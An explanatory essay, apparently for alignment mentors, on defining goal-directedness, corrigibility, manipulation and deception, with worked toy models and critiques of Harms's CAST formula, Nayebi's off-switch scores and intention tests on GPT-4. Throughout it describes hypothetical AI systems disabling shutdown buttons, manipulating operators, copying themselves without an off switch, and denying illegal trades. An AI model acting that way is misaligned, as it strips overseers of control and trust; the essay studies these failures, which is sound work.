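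For that purpose he prefers definitions that predict which systems will become goal-directed from how developers train them. His reasons were that no AI systems with human-level general ability existed to observe, that a deceptive system's behaviour could mislead observers, and that developers who built a dangerous system would need to know what to change in training. Shimi wanted to first find a definition that researchers could check in a system, and then study how goal-directedness arises in training. Ngo thought researchers had to do both together, gradually revising a tentative definition in response to examples and counterexamples.

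Shimi later announced that he had been wrong about the backward approach, and thanked John Wentworth for pushing him to start from applications. By neglecting them, he wrote, he had gone off on tangents with no way to check their relevance. He now derived requirements from four uses of the concept:

1. Only systems with high goal-directedness should develop subgoals such as self-preservation, though not all of them need do so.
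2. The definition should cover competent systems that fall short of the best possible behaviour, as AlphaGo does.
3. The arguments in *Risks from Learned Optimization* should apply to every goal-directed system.
4. Systems that choose actions their supervisor would approve of should be less goal-directed than pure maximizers.

Shimi shared the intuition behind the fourth requirement but couldn't yet give a convincing reason for it. The first requirement is more useful to a mentor, because a single system with low goal-directedness and a drive for self-preservation would refute a definition.

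### A program that looks one hour ahead

The two standards disagree about systems that are short-sighted but efficient. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program runs a warehouse and chooses the plan that ships the most parcels. It multiplies the value of a parcel shipped t hours from now by γᵗ, where γ is a discount parameter between 0 and 1. Its operators intend to switch it off for good at the end of the hour. It could stop them by disabling the switch, which would cost it 5 parcels now and let it ship 40 in every later hour. The value of doing so is

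−5 + 40 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = −5 + 40γ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 the result is −5 + 360 = 355, so the program disables the switch. With γ = 0 it is −5, so the program lets the operators go ahead. The program changes its decision at γ = 1/9.

The program with γ = 0 has the goal of shipping as many parcels as possible this hour. That goal predicts its behavior, and the program finds another route when a pallet blocks an aisle and wastes no moves. By Dennett's standard or a psychologist's, it is as goal-directed as the other program. But the argument that goal-directed systems resist shutdown doesn't hold for it in this case, so someone who judges definitions by that argument has a reason to exclude it. On the reviewers' checklist, a definition that ranks the two programs equally fails the horizon test. Shimi's later requirements don't easily settle whether to count it as goal-directed either.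 The first allows a highly goal-directed system without self-preservation, but the third counts against including this program, because the arguments about deception assume that a system cares about later outcomes.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, written at MIRI under Hubinger's mentorship, revises the list and drops the horizon test. It treats far-sighted agents as more dangerous than near-sighted ones but no more goal-directed, since their mechanisms can differ by a single discount parameter. A mentee who follows this revision can call both warehouse programs goal-directed, but then has to add far-sightedness as a separate premise in the argument about shutdown. Even a short-sighted program, with γ = 0, might resist being switched off ten minutes into the hour, because it would lose most of that hour's parcels.

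The other four tests now apply to a system's internal workings. The part that represents the goal should be compact, and describing the system in terms of goals should help predict its internal structure. A separate process should pursue the goal efficiently and work in many environments. These tests can give a different result from the behavioural ones, because a program that solves mazes might take the same route whether it searches every path or relies on good rules of thumb. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that systems which behave as if they have goals will also contain explicit goals and optimization, perhaps only when the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough. It leaves open how much a large collection of rules of thumb could achieve without any search.

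## Requirements and formal results: definitions of corrigibility

Shimi and his colleagues collected their tests for goal-directedness from the existing literature. Corrigibility had a list of requirements almost from the start. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagined an agent with a shutdown button and looked for a utility function that would make it behave well. They set five requirements, which Aran Nayebi paraphrases in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026). In short:

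1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause anyone else to press it.
4. Any sub-agents or successors it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. As long as nobody shuts it down, it maximizes the utility function its designers intended.

An agent can meet the first requirement, "shuts down when asked", by keeping everyone away from the button, just as such a system met the one-second rule. A mentee defining corrigibility might still stop at that requirement, because it sounds like the whole idea. Every agent in this table shuts down when someone presses its button, and each of the other requirements excludes a different degenerate solution.

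| Agent | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|
| Talks its operators out of pressing the button | 2 |
| Frightens its operators until one of them presses it | 3 |
| Sends a copy of itself, without a button, to another server | 4 |
| Does nothing at all, like a brick with a button glued on | 5 |

The third requirement is the most disputed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops it, and *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) proposes AI systems whose goal is to be shut down. If such a system gets hold of its own off-button, it presses the button and does no further harm. Soares and his colleagues worried that it would manipulate people into shutting it down when it couldn't reach the button. Goldstein argues that this problem is less serious than they feared.

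### Paying the agent to accept shutdown

Suppose running is worth 10 to an agent and being shut down is worth 2. If its operators are certain to press the shutdown button, the agent gains 8 by blocking it. If they press it with probability one half, the agent expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6 without blocking, so it gains 4 by blocking.

Utility indifference is an attempt to remove this incentive by compensating the agent for being shut down. The amount has to be exactly right.

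| Compensation | Value of being shut down | Gain from blocking a certain press |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 13 | −3 |

With a reward of 5, the agent still wants to block the button, while with 11 it wants someone to press it. Only 8 makes it indifferent. If the agent finds a better way to do its job and running becomes worth 12, the right reward becomes 10, so the designers can't use a fixed amount. They have to give the agent whatever it would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button, so the agent must be able to calculate that amount.

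Now suppose the button runs on a battery, and replacing the battery lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent gets 10 if the button works, whether or not anyone presses it, and also gets 10 if the button is dead. Replacing the battery would leave it with 9.9, so it lets the battery run out.

The fourth requirement fails. If a successor that obeys shutdown commands costs 0.1 more to build than one that ignores them, the agent builds the cheaper one. None of the five requirements, as paraphrased, explicitly requires the agent to maintain its own button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, does include that condition, saying that the AI system should want to preserve the switch and its behaviour even if it can modify itself. The battery example is a direct counterexample to that version.

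Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, describes a worse case, in which an indifferent agent has a weapon that would kill everyone. The agent doesn't care about the button, but people can interfere with its work in many other ways, so it has a reason to use the weapon. Soares and his colleagues wrote that no proposal had yet been shown to meet all their requirements.

### What a theorem adds

When the battery refutes a design, the builder can change it, and the breaker has to find another counterexample. A theorem can rule out a whole class of designs at once, including some nobody has thought of.

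The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved such a theorem in 2024, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates it. An agent can try to prevent a button press, leave the button alone, or try to get it pressed. These options give increasing probabilities of a press. With invented probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the same values as before, the agent expects:

- prevent: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2
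- leave: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6
- press: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8

Thornley makes six assumptions. One is that the agent plans by backward induction, working out what it would do later in each case before choosing its first move. Another is that it cares only about the chances of the outcomes that follow, not about whether anyone has manipulated its shutdown button. Under all six, the agent acts on its preferences between what it can get if the button is pressed and what it can get if it isn't. It will try to prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good while running, and to cause shutdown if it thinks the opposite.

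A mentor can use the theorem to question a mentee who claims to have an agent that leaves its button alone. The mentee should be able to say which of the theorem's assumptions the agent violates, or why the agent has no preference between the two kinds of outcome. Utility indifference works by removing that preference.

Someone could instead deny that the agent is indifferent to manipulation of its button. If the agent loses 4 whenever it tampers, preventing a press is worth 9.2 − 4 = 5.2, less than the 6 it gets by leaving the button alone. But if running becomes worth 100, preventing a press is worth 90.2 − 4 = 86.2 and leaving the button alone is worth 51, so the agent tampers again. To rule out tampering, the penalty has to be larger than any value the agent could get from the job.

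The theorem doesn't show that actual AI systems will resist shutdown. Whether a trained network plans by backward induction, or has stable preferences at all, is an empirical question.

### Five scores with unequal weights

Nayebi gives the safety terms more weight than the task and claims the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the "off-switch game". In this game, an AI assistant can act at once and bypass the off switch, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait for a human to either allow it or turn the assistant off.

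He begins with an impossibility result about agents that maximize a single stream of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In the class of worlds he considers, shutdown gives the agent 0 reward forever, and one available action rewires the agent so that it receives more than twice the normal maximum reward from then on. Some catastrophes also give a positive reward, because the designers measured the wrong thing. No single reward function meets all five requirements across this class of worlds.

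Suppose ordinary rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Rewiring is attractive because honest work is worth at most 10 in total, while rewiring for 2.1 per step, starting with the next step, is worth 2.1 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 18.9. However, fixing the reward for shutdown at 0 rules out compensation, so the result doesn't cover utility indifference.

The proposed assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores:

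- Deference is +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
- Switch access is 0 if the assistant's move leaves the off switch as likely to work as it would be if the assistant did nothing, and negative otherwise.
- Truthfulness is +1 if everything the assistant says is true, given the state of the world and what it has observed, and −1 otherwise.
- Caution is 0 if a set of other quantities, such as the chance that someone can still shut the assistant down, stays as it would have been without the assistant's move. It falls towards −1 as they change.
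- Usefulness is the value of the task to the human, which always lies between −B and B.

If w₁ to w₅ are the weights in that order, they must decrease and satisfy

w₁ > w₃ + ½w₄ + Bw₅, w₃ > ½w₄ + Bw₅, and w₄ > (2B/s)w₅,

where s is the smallest caution penalty that has to outweigh the task. Take B = 10 and s = 0.5. The weights 74, 50, 42, 41 and 1 meet the conditions. If the assistant acts without permission, it loses 2 × 74 = 148 on deference. The most it could gain on truthfulness, caution and usefulness is 2 × 42 + 41 + 2 × 10 = 145, so it waits. A more valuable job can't change this, because B limits how useful any job can be.

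For a single round, Nayebi proves that the best policy meets every requirement except the fourth, which doesn't apply because a one-round assistant has no successors. He also allows for errors. With the weights above, the safety terms win by margins of 3, 23 and 0.5, and the bound on the probability of a failure is the combined error times

1/3 + 1/23 + 1/0.5 ≈ 2.4.

With a combined error of 0.1, failures can therefore occur up to 24% of the time. The designers can widen the margins by choosing larger weights, but this may also increase errors in the weighted sum.

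The guarantee for many rounds needs much stronger assumptions. The fourth requirement holds because the model defines every new sub-agent as inheriting all five scores. That is a legitimate modelling choice, but it rules out by assumption the copy without a shutdown button. A real AI system might be able to write a program with other goals.

The assumption about time is easier to miss. Let γ be the factor by which each round counts less than the one before. Nayebi requires each margin to be greater than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + Bw₅. The margin for caution is sw₄ − 2Bw₅, which is less than w₄ because s is at most 1. M is more than 4w₄, because the first three weights are all larger than w₄. The requirement therefore implies

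w₄ > 8w₄γ/(1 − γ),

which is true only if γ < 1/9. With the weights in the example, γ would have to be below about 0.001.

The theorem therefore covers only assistants that give the next round less than a ninth of the weight of the present one. Such an assistant has little reason to resist shutdown anyway. The warehouse program also let its operators switch it off when γ was below 1/9, and nobody had designed it to be corrigible. (The matching thresholds are a coincidence.)

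A perfectly corrigible assistant may not be beneficial, since it may obediently carry out a harmful plan. Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other. To guarantee that the assistant does no net harm in one round, he assumes that the human turns it off whenever the proposed action seems worse than shutdown, given what the human knows, and that immediate shutdown would not be harmful on average. For many rounds, his definitions, taken literally, require the least useful safe round to be as useful as the best possible round.

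He also proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the corrigibility conditions, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Inspectors can still check for violations over a limited number of steps. He acknowledges that the framework isn't ready for use with current language models, because developers would first have to find ways to learn the five scores.

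### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms thinks it is a mistake to meet the requirements one at a time. He compares this to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together. If the half-finished animals keep dying, we can't tell from that whether a whole animal would live. In 2024 he proposed CAST, short for "corrigibility as singular target", which means training an AI system to have corrigibility as its only goal.

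Harms calls an agent corrigible if it "robustly acts to empower the principal to freely fix flaws" in how it is built, how it thinks and what it does. The principal is the person the agent works for. Fixing an action includes fixing its consequences, and the agent should particularly avoid creating problems that the principal didn't foresee. "Robustly" means the agent keeps doing this even when it is damaged or mistaken. "Freely" excludes an agent that secretly controls the principal.

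This definition handles several earlier cases without a separate clause for each. An agent that talks its operators out of pressing the button doesn't leave them free, and an agent that lets the battery die doesn't empower them. But "empower" and "freely" need defining as much as "corrigible" does, so Harms tried to express them mathematically.

His formula for a person's power in a situation x is

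power(x) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)].

The terms are:

- x is the person's surroundings, including the AI system.
- v is a possible set of values, written as a utility function on a fixed scale.
- v′ is another set of values, drawn independently of v.
- d is the outcome if the person acts as someone with values v would, while everything else about them, such as their body language, reflects v′.
- d′ is the outcome if their actions and everything else reflect v′.
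- E is the average over all the random draws.

Both sets of values come from a fixed distribution, Q, which gives simpler values more weight. Q is deliberately not the AI system's estimate of what the person wants. If it were, the system could raise the person's power by making their values more random.

The formula thus measures how much better things go, judged by v, when someone acts on v than when they act on other values. Harms illustrates it with Queen Alice, who rates broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability 0.645 and each of the others with probability 0.1775, for an expected value of

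0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 + 0.1775 × (−50) = 44.5.

If she ordered according to randomly chosen values, each food would be equally likely, and the average by her real values would be 40/3 ≈ 13.3. Her power is about 31, and it rises to about 57 if her servants always bring what she orders.

If the servants ignore her orders and read her favourite food from her body language, she always gets pizza, but her power is 0. This is why d combines the actions of one set of values with the body language of another. Harms wanted the world to respond to people's actions, and didn't count someone as powerful just because an observant servant satisfies their wishes.

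The formula also passes a test that a reader suggested, in which the AI system forces its principal to order pizza because pizza is the easiest food to provide. The principal then orders pizza whatever their values are, so both averages are equal and the principal's power is again 0.

A policy's empowerment is the power people can expect to have under that policy minus the power they would have if the system did nothing. Harms then defined

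corrigibility = empowerment × similarity.

Similarity compares the values people are likely to have under the policy with those they would have if the system did nothing. It is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. It is meant to penalize a system that empowers people by brainwashing them into having more convenient values.

Harms warned that the formula was "assuredly wrong" and that he didn't trust himself to see all its problems. He noticed that subtracting the second average could reward a system for making outcomes worse by some people's values, but he wasn't sure how much that mattered. He preferred to train AI systems on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour rather than on an approximation of the formula.

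### How the formula rewards ruin

In 2025, a forum member who writes as Towards_Keeperhood asked Harms to work through a toy problem. While doing so, Harms found that the formula rewards an AI system for ruining the universe.

To see this, suppose that people's actions fully reveal the values behind them and that the system can bring about any outcome it likes. We can then describe its behaviour with a function f(s, t), where s is what the person really values and t is what their action expresses. The formula becomes

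power = E[ v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)) ].

Serving t amounts to doing what people ask. The best f doesn't do this, though Harms had expected it to. An invented example shows why. A plot of land can become a garden, a workshop or a poisoned wasteland. Half of the possible people value a garden at 100 and a workshop at 0, and the other half reverse these values. Everyone values the wasteland at −100.

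An obedient system builds whatever the person asks for. A ruinous system first compares the request with what the person really wants, then builds what the person asked for if the two differ and poisons the plot if they match.

| v | v′ | Obedient system | Ruinous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| garden | garden | 100 − 100 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| garden | workshop | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − (−100) = 200 |
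| workshop | garden | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 − (−100) = 200 |
| workshop | workshop | 100 − 100 = 0 | −100 − (−100) = 0 |
| Average | | 50 | 100 |

The system that poisons the plot scores twice as high. When v and v′ are the same, the two terms cancel, so poisoning the plot doesn't lower the score. When they differ, the system gets credit for obeying a request that doesn't match the person's wishes, and because of the minus sign, the damage to the plot raises the score.

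Real people usually ask for what they want, so the system would almost always poison the plot. The similarity factor doesn't prevent this, because the system can do it without changing anyone's values. Harms adds that the system could easily ruin things by making itself incorrigible and then turning as much of the universe as possible into garbage.

The obvious repair is to delete the second average. In the example, the obedient system then scores 100 and the ruinous one scores 0. But if a request is ambiguous, the system has a reason to do whatever simple or typical values favour. Harms worries that most values favour gaining power, so the system might accumulate power until the person makes their wishes clear.

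He also considered keeping the second average but drawing a third set of values, v*, so that the last term becomes v(f(v*, v′)). The matched cases no longer cancel, and the obedient system wins by 50 to 25. The revised formula scores each outcome by its value to someone with the values the request expresses, minus its average value over all possible values. But subtracting that average rewards outcomes that people with other values dislike. When someone asks for a garden, an ordinary one scores 100 − 50 = 50, while a garden worth 95 to garden lovers and −100 to workshop lovers scores 95 − (−2.5) = 97.5. The system would build the slightly worse garden because workshop lovers would hate it.

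Harms decided to keep the formula only as a cautionary tale and added warnings to his original posts. As far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had checked the mathematics seriously, and none of the researchers who read it had seemed to notice the problem. Working through the cases for just two sets of values and three outcomes is enough to expose it.

### Near misses

Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, convinced Harms of the second flaw, which was in the argument for CAST. The hope had been that developers wouldn't have to get corrigibility exactly right, because a nearly corrigible system would help them find its remaining flaws, so each version would be more corrigible than the last. Paul Christiano had described this as a broad basin, in which a ball rolls towards the bottom from any starting point.

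Harms now thinks the picture leaves out a difficulty. It places systems near each other when they are similarly corrigible, but developers change a system by adjusting its parameters or design. A small change to a network can greatly change its corrigibility, and making a system slightly more corrigible can require a completely different network. For example, if neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it, a nearly corrigible network would be close to the goal in the picture, but developers would need a new architecture to get there.

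The only remedy he offers for this is a better theory of how minds work. He expects that developers without such a theory will run out of visible flaws to fix long before the system is reliably corrigible, and won't know whether they have fixed the underlying causes. Gillen and John Wentworth persuaded him of this.

Harms still considers corrigibility a promising target, and simpler than human values as a whole. There is little evidence from actual systems for or against this view. When Robert Wiblin interviewed him in October 2025, there were essentially no benchmarks, training runs or empirical papers on CAST.

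### Does manipulation have a definition?

Even without the minus sign, Harms's formula would have another weakness, the similarity factor. Suppose a conversation raises the probability that someone cares about the welfare of pigs from 50% to 90%. Under one of the similarity measures Harms suggests, the factor falls from 1 to about 0.69, whether the AI system used lurid stories or a careful argument. Harms recognized from the beginning that this would discourage a system from even discussing the history of philosophy.

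A reader pointed out a worse consequence, that the system can't protect people from other manipulators because it has to keep their values close to what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms agreed, and added that the system might even have to manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have done so in its absence. He suggested comparing the policy with a system that freezes for only one minute. Other people's influence outside that minute would then be nearly the same in both cases, so the system could protect its principal.

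Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that any such repair will produce a clean definition. An AI system can avoid shutdown by disabling the button or by persuading people that they don't want to press it. A definition that excludes the second method has to distinguish manipulation from good advice, which is difficult because human goals are unsettled and good advice changes them too.

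In his account, people normally draw the line by tracing an action back to someone's free will. If Bob lies about what a button does and Carol presses it, people trace the press to Bob's wishes, not Carol's. But Carol's wishes also have causes, such as her upbringing and whether she has eaten. The better an AI system can predict how those causes affect her, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision was really hers. People also tend to call influence "counsel" when they approve of it and "manipulation" when they don't.

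Byrnes goes through several alternatives and finds problems with each:

- One could ask whether the system moves people towards what they would want after unlimited reflection. It isn't clear that such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train the kind of AI system he studies to have such an abstract goal.
- One could require the system not to care what people end up wanting. But a system that explains a difficult idea has to care whether people understand it, and what they believe affects what they want.
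- One could penalize large effects on people. Good advice can have effects as large as manipulation.

The last objection also applies to the five-score assistant. Nayebi relies on the caution score to block statements that are true but misleading. The score measures how much an action changes a set of quantities compared with doing nothing, and someone has to choose quantities that distinguish a misleading truth from a useful one.

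Harms replied that his formula concerns a person's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, and not their plans. The AI system may tell someone that a store is closed, even if that changes their plan to go there. It shouldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much they care about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his criticism of the formula, but he still couldn't use the distinction because he knows of no way to give an AI system a goal that complex and abstract. The distinction is also hard to apply when someone learns how farmers keep pigs and comes to care more about them, because the facts may have changed their values or shown them what their values already implied.

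One reader argued that manipulation must have a natural definition because any general intelligence needs one. A system solves a hard problem by splitting it into smaller ones, and it would fail if the part working on one subproblem could take over the other parts for its own purposes. Capable systems must therefore have some way to stop their parts from manipulating each other. Byrnes answered that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater to wear out that evening remembers why they're drying it, so they don't shrink it in a hot dryer. The reader replied that people do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Even if the argument is right, it shows only that a definition is likely to exist, not what it is.

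Another reader proposed using people's own judgements about which changes of mind are legitimate. Many people know they would want more heroin after trying it, but refuse it because they don't trust the opinion they would then have. They might judge a conversation with a manipulative AI system the same way. This approach takes into account whether people endorse the process beforehand, which a comparison of their values before and after leaves out. The reader admitted that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and expected the answer to be as complicated as human values.

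A third reader thought at least part of the concept could be defined without free will. Suppose one agent tells another falsehoods or partial truths, and the other forms false beliefs and acts on them in a way that serves the first agent's preferences. We can describe what went wrong without asking whose will was free. This describes deception, but it does not cover an AI system that changes what people want by telling them only the truth.

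## Definitions of deception: philosophical cases and language-model tests

Deception seems easier to define than manipulation because it concerns beliefs, which are either true or false. Theorists mostly agree that the victim ends up with a false belief, but they disagree about whether deception requires intent.

Park and colleagues define deception functionally, as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" to serve some end other than truth. The word "systematic" is meant to exclude accidental errors. The definition doesn't require intention. They describe their interest as "more behavioral than philosophical", since a system that regularly misleads people does the same harm whether or not it means to.

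The rival definition requires intention. Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt developed a mathematical version in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies it to two small games. Under this definition, a deceiver intentionally causes someone else to hold a "false belief that is not believed to be true" by the deceiver. In the mathematical version, an agent's beliefs and intentions are inferred from how it behaves and how it would behave in different circumstances.

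### A bluff in a war game

In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The signaller knows which it is, but its target doesn't. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller scores 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

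Suppose the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. Neither can do better by changing only its own policy. A weak signaller gets 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating, because the target would then attack.

1. **Belief.** An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false. The target holds back. It would also hold back if it could see that the signaller was strong, and it would attack if it could see that the signaller was weak. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, which is false.
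2. **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some other policy would be at least as good. Always defending is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 to the signaller. The honest policy, which retreats when weak, is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would be worth 3. The signaller therefore bluffs in order to prevent an attack.
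3. **Deception.** The signaller deceives the target about a statement if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the statement, and the signaller doesn't believe it.

The weak signaller meets all three conditions. It defends whether it observes that it is strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak. The definition still gives the right answer, because the last condition only requires the signaller not to hold the false belief that it is strong.

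That leniency causes a problem in other cases. Suppose a car seller sincerely but wrongly believes that the mileage counter is accurate, and would have vouched for it anyway to make the sale. Nothing the seller does depends on the mileage, so by the behavioural test the seller has no belief about it and counts as deceiving the buyer. By the definition in words, the seller is not deceiving the buyer.

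The belief test also counts caution as belief. Someone who hears that there is a 20% chance of rain takes an umbrella. She would take it if she knew it would rain and leave it if she knew it wouldn't, so by the test she believes it will rain. Suppose a friend gave her the forecast to get her to take the umbrella, and it doesn't rain. The friend intentionally caused her decision, and by the test she has a false belief that the friend doesn't share. Taken literally, the three conditions classify an accurate forecast as deception. A mentee could fix this by measuring how sure she is, for example by asking how heavy the umbrella would have to be before she left it at home.

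Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition in training. A program checked every possible situation in the game and blocked any policy that met the three conditions. The signaller learned to bluff without this check and learned the best honest policy with it. Another method, which removed the signaller's influence on the target during training, worked equally well in the war game. With that method, the signaller learned nothing in the other game, where it could score only by influencing the target's bet. Both games are simple enough to solve by hand, so they barely test the definition's loopholes.

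### Six cases

The table applies the two definitions as stated in words. The functional definition concerns regular patterns, so each case stands for a habit.

| Case | Functional definition | Intentional definition |
|---|---|---|
| A true statement meant to mislead | Yes | Yes |
| A falsehood the speaker believes | Depends on why it recurs | No |
| A poker bluff that works | Yes | Yes |
| A stick insect's camouflage | Disputed | No |
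| Silence | Yes, if it produces false beliefs | Disputed |
| A language model repeating an error from its training data | Yes, but critics object | No, unless the model picks the error for its effect |

Misleading someone with a true statement is a clear case of deception. An employee asked about a report they haven't finished might truthfully answer, "I sent you a file last night". Joseph Ellin, quoted on the university course page *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, calls this deception but not lying. A test that only checks whether sentences are false will miss it.

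The definitions differ on whether sincere falsehoods count as deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that philosophers have criticized the old definition, "to cause to believe what is false", for including honest mistakes. The functional definition excludes isolated mistakes, but it may include a sales team that believes its own false script. If the firm keeps whichever scripts sell best, the false beliefs are systematic and serve an outcome other than truth.

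Both definitions count bluffing in poker as deception. Park and colleagues cite Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding, as an example. Players consent to being bluffed by playing, but their consent seems to affect whether bluffing is wrong more than whether it is deception.

A stick insect reliably misleads predators, which helps it survive. Park and colleagues' definition refers to patterns of behaviour, so one could exclude the insect because it misleads only through its body. A mentor looking for the simplest thing that meets the definition might then propose a motorized scarecrow that waves its arms when crows land. Most people would say that the farmer, not the scarecrow, is deceiving the crows. The definition excludes the scarecrow because it focuses on patterns that result from the system itself optimizing for something other than truth, and the scarecrow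 optimizes for nothing. But the definition then depends on what counts as optimization, which is itself difficult to define.

Silence is harder to classify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people cannot lie by omission, but they can lie by staying silent if they have agreed that silence will mean something. Deception is broader than lying, and Ellin counts deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion as deception. Suppose a seller never mentions that a house is damp. A buyer who assumes it is dry has a false belief, while one who never thinks about damp only lacks a true belief. Philosophers disagree about whether preventing true beliefs is enough for deception, according to the abstract of the encyclopedia's entry (2008).

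Park and colleagues' functional definition of deception includes models that repeat common misconceptions, such as that cracking your knuckles can cause arthritis, because developers trained these models to imitate text and not only to be accurate. In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, independent researcher Shkolnikov (2026) objects that a model can repeat a misconception simply because its training made those words likely. He accepts the functional definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model produced an output. Park and colleagues also cite a finding that models give more of these wrong answers to users who seem less educated. Imitation could explain this too, though it seems more calculated, if people who write like those users tend to get worse answers in the training data.

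### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed the test for intention further. (Ward and MacDermott had funding from a British doctoral training centre. The paper thanks several reading groups for feedback but doesn't say who supervised whom.)

The first version of their definition of intention distinguishes intended effects from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if the money were guaranteed anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

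The second version covers actions done for several reasons. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and none of these reasons alone would be enough to make her give. The test therefore guarantees a set of outcomes together, and requires the set to be as small as possible so that it excludes side effects she doesn't intend, such as receiving the charity's newsletter.

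The third version specifies the circumstances in which an outcome is intended. A spy uses signals to send submarines towards minefields, but some signals are lost, and a submarine occasionally heads for a minefield by chance. The spy intends only the arrivals that depend on a signal.

A last step removes the need to know the agent's goals. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, the agent counts as having intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with the definition based on the agent's own goals if the agent acts optimally whatever the observer changes, and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Few real systems meet those conditions, and they recognize that the behavioural test covers "a very broad range of systems". For example, a thermostat stops heating when another heater keeps the room at 19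 degrees, so under this test it counts as intending the room to be warm.

They tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in single demonstrations without success rates. The demonstrations tested for intention rather than deception.

- A user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended the user to get medical help.
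- GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued when the user said "apple".
- GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. By the test, it had intended to teach them.

Ward and colleagues are unsure about the last verdict. GPT-4 may not have recognized what it was translating until the user named the explosive, or the name may have led GPT-4 to put more weight on avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. The banana demonstration is stronger because it has a control, in which the user names a different fruit. A similar control for C-4 would have the user name the explosive without claiming to know how to make it.

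### False outputs and deceptive choices

Shkolnikov imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to say it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it says that it will trade and won't admit it. Under a test based only on these statements, this would count as deceitful, although the system does not choose the denial for its effect on anyone.

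To rule out such cases, Shkolnikov compares two falsehoods a model could tell in a simulated market, denying an illegal trade it made and confessing to one it did not make. Only the denial protects any gains. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model favours the denial in 80 of 100 cases. If it also favours the false confession in 75 of 100, it is probably just bad at reporting what it did. If it favours the false confession in only 5, protecting the gains seems to influence its answer.

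He infers the model's preference from the scores it gives to possible answers, before random sampling picks one, so that an unlucky draw isn't mistaken for a preference. But if only the ranking matters, a model that gives the false answer a 49% chance counts as preferring the truth, even though it would mislead people almost half the time.

In his experiments on two families of open-weight models, some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the mechanism it suggested. In other cases, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer. These cases are much closer to what the intentional definition requires than a count of false statements is.

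*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind, describes a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. The paper recommends similar experiments on language models.

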